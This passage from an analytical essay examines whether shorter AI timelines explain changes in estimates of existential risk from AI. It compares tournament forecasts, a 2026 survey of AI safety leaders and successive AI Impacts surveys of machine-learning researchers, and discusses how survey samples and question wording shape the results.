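Timelines probably explain only part of the gap. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, only half of the experts' 3%, and the experts' figure did not assume that such AI would arrive by then. The increase also does not show that the superforecasters thought early AI more dangerous than late AI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If all the risk they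 saw had depended on AGI arriving by then, assuming its arrival would have multiplied their estimate by 1/0.13, or almost eight.

It is also hard to say how long the superforecasters' timelines were, because their answers depended heavily on the definition:

- They gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, using the tournament's definition.
- They gave 13% by 2070 for AGI, defined in the later survey as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has comparably profound effects.
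- They gave 3.75% by 2070 for transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

Skilled forecasters also disagree about the risk. Samotsvety, a separate group of 13 forecasters, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. These are different events, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but the wording alone probably doesn't explain a twelvefold difference.

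By spring 2026, experts no longer had shorter timelines than superforecasters on every measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030. New estimates from both groups could therefore test whether timelines caused most of the 2022 gap in their risk estimates. If they did, the gap should have narrowed a great deal.

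### AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked participants for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their median date for AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

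Participants with earlier AGI dates tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). Differences in AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in the estimates (r² ≈ 0.06). With only 59 participants, the correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The deadline channel can explain little of even this weak relationship. Every participant's median date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, so nearly all of them probably thought AGI very likely by 2100, and an earlier date could hardly raise F(2100). If the correlation is real, the participants with shorter timelines must have given a higher c, or something else must have influenced both answers.

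Timelines were more closely related to participants' priorities than to their estimates of the risk. Participants who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more of the field's resources to the danger of AI takeover, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards devoting less.

The way people enter the field may hide a stronger relationship. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to make a career of AI safety unless they think AGI is extremely dangerous, whereas someone who expects it in 2030 may join even if they think the danger is moderate. People in the field with long timelines would then have an unusually high c. One commenter on the results pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become safety leaders. Another thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

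The question also covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause, not just from AI. One participant said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Participants disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. Some did not count a future in which AI systems were in charge but human values still had a major influence.

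The difference between the tournament's 3% for 2022 and the summit's 25% for 2026 is not evidence that concern rose eightfold while timelines shortened, because the figures come from different people answering questions about different events. Measuring a change among safety researchers would take repeated surveys with the same wording, preferably of the same people. Few safety researchers answered such questions both before and after GPT-3.

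### Machine-learning authors, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has run the best-known repeated survey of AI researchers, though most of the people it asks do not specialise in safety. It contacts researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences and asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question.

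*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the group's 50% dates for human-level AI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. AI Impacts collected the fourth wave in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, summarises the results. The risk columns show answers to a general question about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A dash means the comparison has no figure for that wave.

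| Wave | Respondents | Human-level AI, 50% date | All occupations, 50% date | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

GPT-3 had little visible effect on this group's dates. Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, the date for human-level AI moved by only one year, and the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. That same summer, Cotra moved her median ten years closer. The group's date for human-level AI then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT. Even if the survey's risk figures went back to 2016, they could not show how machine-learning authors responded to shorter timelines after GPT-3, because their timelines had barely shortened by mid-2022.

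From 2023 to 2024, the forecast date for human-level AI moved another five years closer, and the median risk estimate doubled from 5% to 10%. This looks like a large response to a small change in dates. The risk question has no deadline, so earlier dates could raise the estimates only by raising c, unless some respondents had doubted that human-level AI would ever exist.

The mean, by contrast, rose by only about an eighth. Because people round their answers, the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares language models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

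Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered one of three versions of the question in 2024 gave at least 10%. If only one or two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen back below 10%. The median could also hide a real change. A median of 5% would not move if everyone who had answered 1% switched to 4% and everyone who had answered 10% switched to 30%.

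Answers to another question, which does not ask for probabilities, also suggest a modest increase in concern. The share of researchers who would be most optimistic if AI development went "much slower" over the next five years rose from 5% to 9%. But the same share of respondents in 2024 (34%) preferred faster development as preferred slower development.

### Changes in the sample and the wording

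The survey's respondents changed between waves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 wave contacted researchers who had published at either of two conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and that 21% replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on the same conferences and kept almost all of the questions. But the 2024 wave covered six publication venues, and only about 10% of those contacted replied. Some of the difference between the 2022 and 2024 results may therefore come from asking different kinds of researchers.

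Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. These researchers see new systems first, so underrepresenting them could make the group's dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the potential of AI, which would make the dates too early. A constant bias in either direction would have little effect on changes over time, but the first bias has probably grown as the companies have published less.

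The wording of the question affects the dates more than eight years of progress did. In the 2024 wave, the 50% date was 2042 for human-level AI but 2098 for automating every occupation. That 56-year gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the date for human-level AI moved earlier between 2016 and 2024. Forecasts also differ significantly depending on whether a survey asks how likely human-level AI is within ten years or in how many years it will have a 10% chance of existing.

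Combining the questions and reporting a range can help avoid false precision. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends saying that the researchers gave full automation of tasks or occupations a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. With a range that wide, shifting the median by five years changes F(T) only slightly for most deadlines.

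The risk answers also depend on how the question is asked. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with the 10% median, since a person can think a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else. But it suggests that many respondents had not thought much about the probability before somebody asked them for it, and such answers are weak evidence about whether shorter timelines changed anyone's reasoning.

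Surveying the same people over time would at least avoid the problem of changing samples. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that included a panel of people who answered the same timeline question in 2016 and 2019, but both rounds took place before GPT-3.
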